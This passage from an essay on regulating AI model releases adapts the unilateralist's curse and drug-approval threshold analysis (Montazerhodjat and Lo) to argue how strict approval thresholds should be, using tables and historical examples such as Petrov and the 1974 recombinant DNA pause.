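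The calculation also assumes that the worst models are the easiest to recognise. Sah and Stiglitz make a similar assumption in a version of their model where a project's chance of acceptance rises steadily with its value. They think the worst projects can lose far more than the best can gain, yet they find that this favours the polyarchy, because judges seldom disagree about a terrible project and a second chance rarely lets it through. This conclusion would not hold for a disaster that looks like an ordinary doubtful case.

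Suppose that one AI model in a thousand would cause a loss of 1,000 units but looks to its judges like a model with a value of −2. The other models follow the same bell curve as before. The ten uncorrected developers would then have an expected value of about −0.06 per model, which is worse than if nobody released anything. The unbiased regulator's expected value would fall only from 0.28 to 0.26.

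One way to allow for such cases is to give each unit of harm more weight than each unit of benefit. A regulator should then approve a model only if its estimate of the model's value exceeds a threshold above zero. If true values follow the bell curve and s = 1, the best thresholds are as follows.

| Weight of harm relative to benefit | Best threshold | Useful model (+2) approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 97.7% |
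| 10 | 1.3 | 77% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 7% |

A regulator that gives catastrophe a heavy weight but has noisy assessments must therefore block most useful models. With a weight of 100, halving the noise to s = 0.5 lowers the best threshold from 2.4 to about 1.0 and raises the chance of approving the useful model from 33 to 98 per cent. The regulator could halve the noise by averaging four independent assessments, so spending money on testing can reduce wrongly blocked releases as well as prevent disasters.

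### How the best threshold changes for drugs

Drug regulators usually fix the chance of approving an ineffective drug at 2.5 per cent, whatever the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what the figure would be if it reflected the consequences for patients. They considered a drug that either works or has harmful side effects and no benefit. They used American data on the burden of disease to estimate the harm from each wrong decision and from ineffective treatment during the trial. They then chose the trial size and approval threshold that together minimised the total expected harm.

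| Disease | Best chance of approving an ineffective drug | Required result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 0.59 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 0.97 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 1.40 |
| Usual rule for all diseases | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 2.26 |

The last column converts each percentage using the bell curve. For pancreatic cancer, where only about 1 per cent of patients at the most advanced stage survive five years, refusing an effective drug is much worse than approving an ineffective one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual rule is too permissive. A later version of the paper, by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, gives similar ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

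The same method would usually support stricter thresholds for dangerous AI models. A patient with pancreatic cancer who takes an experimental drug accepts most of the risk and would get most of the benefit. If an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims may never have used the model. The argument for a less strict threshold applies better to an AI system that selects treatments for dying patients and cannot easily harm anyone else.

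Montazerhodjat and Lo also find that a drug meant for 100,000 patients needs a larger trial than one meant for 10,000, because a wrong decision affects more people. By the same reasoning, a regulator should demand more evidence about an AI model that would immediately reach hundreds of millions of users than about a specialised one.

The method can also be run in reverse to infer from a regulator's threshold how it weighs the two errors. In the full-range example, a regulator with s = 1 that uses a threshold of 2.4 treats a unit of harm as about 100 times as important as a unit of benefit. If it published its threshold and an estimate of its noise, the public could debate whether that weight was right. But the data used for drugs would not provide a suitable weight for AI, because they describe common diseases and nothing comparable to a worldwide catastrophe.

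Drug regulators have not fully adopted this approach either. The FDA has issued guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. But the first approach it proposes for designing these trials is still to fix the rate at which ineffective drugs pass, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

### The historical record of unilateral action

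Historical examples may also show how much is lost when actions are wrongly blocked. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone by citing people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. It adds that punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold dissenters back, so a general rule against acting alone would only slow progress further.

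Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone, might not have improved history overall. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. But they suggest that people may remember successful dissenters better than the more numerous ones who failed. Earlier scholars may also have been so deferential to authority that the unilateralist's curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists today win prizes for originality, so this benefit of the curse may now be smaller.

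Several of the examples also fit the curse poorly. It applies to people who share a goal and differ only in their estimates of how to reach it, but Tubman and the slaveholders had different goals. One commenter on the essay made a similar objection about Galileo and Ellsberg, whose opponents had different values or something to hide. Another of the essay's heroes, Stanislav Petrov, was a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles in 1983 to be a false alarm. He is remembered for stopping a possible disaster, so his case is a better argument for independent checks than for letting anyone act.

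The record is also weak evidence about actions that could end civilisation. Another commenter wrote that if one inventor had not created the machine gun, someone else would have slightly later, whereas some new inventions could settle humanity's fate permanently. Others replied that people have feared innovations since the Bronze Age, and that every age has thought its own technology uniquely dangerous. That is a good reason not to treat every new AI model as a potential catastrophe, but past false alarms are weak evidence about very rare, very large losses.

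Suppose that unilateral actions bring one unit of benefit each on average, but a fatal one does a million units of harm. If one action in a million is fatal, the expected harm cancels the benefit. A history of 1,000 actions would contain no fatal one 99.9 per cent of the time at that rate, and 90.5 per cent of the time if the rate were 100 times as high. Unilateral action would be a terrible policy at the higher rate, yet the two histories would usually look the same, and people can never examine a record that includes an error that killed everyone.

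The historical defence is much stronger for models whose worst errors people could survive and correct. It supports requiring a licence only for the few capabilities that might cause irreversible harm and letting developers release the rest freely. Even for those few capabilities, collective restraint need not last long. In mid-1974, a large group of American biologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues report that the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on conditions for resuming the research.
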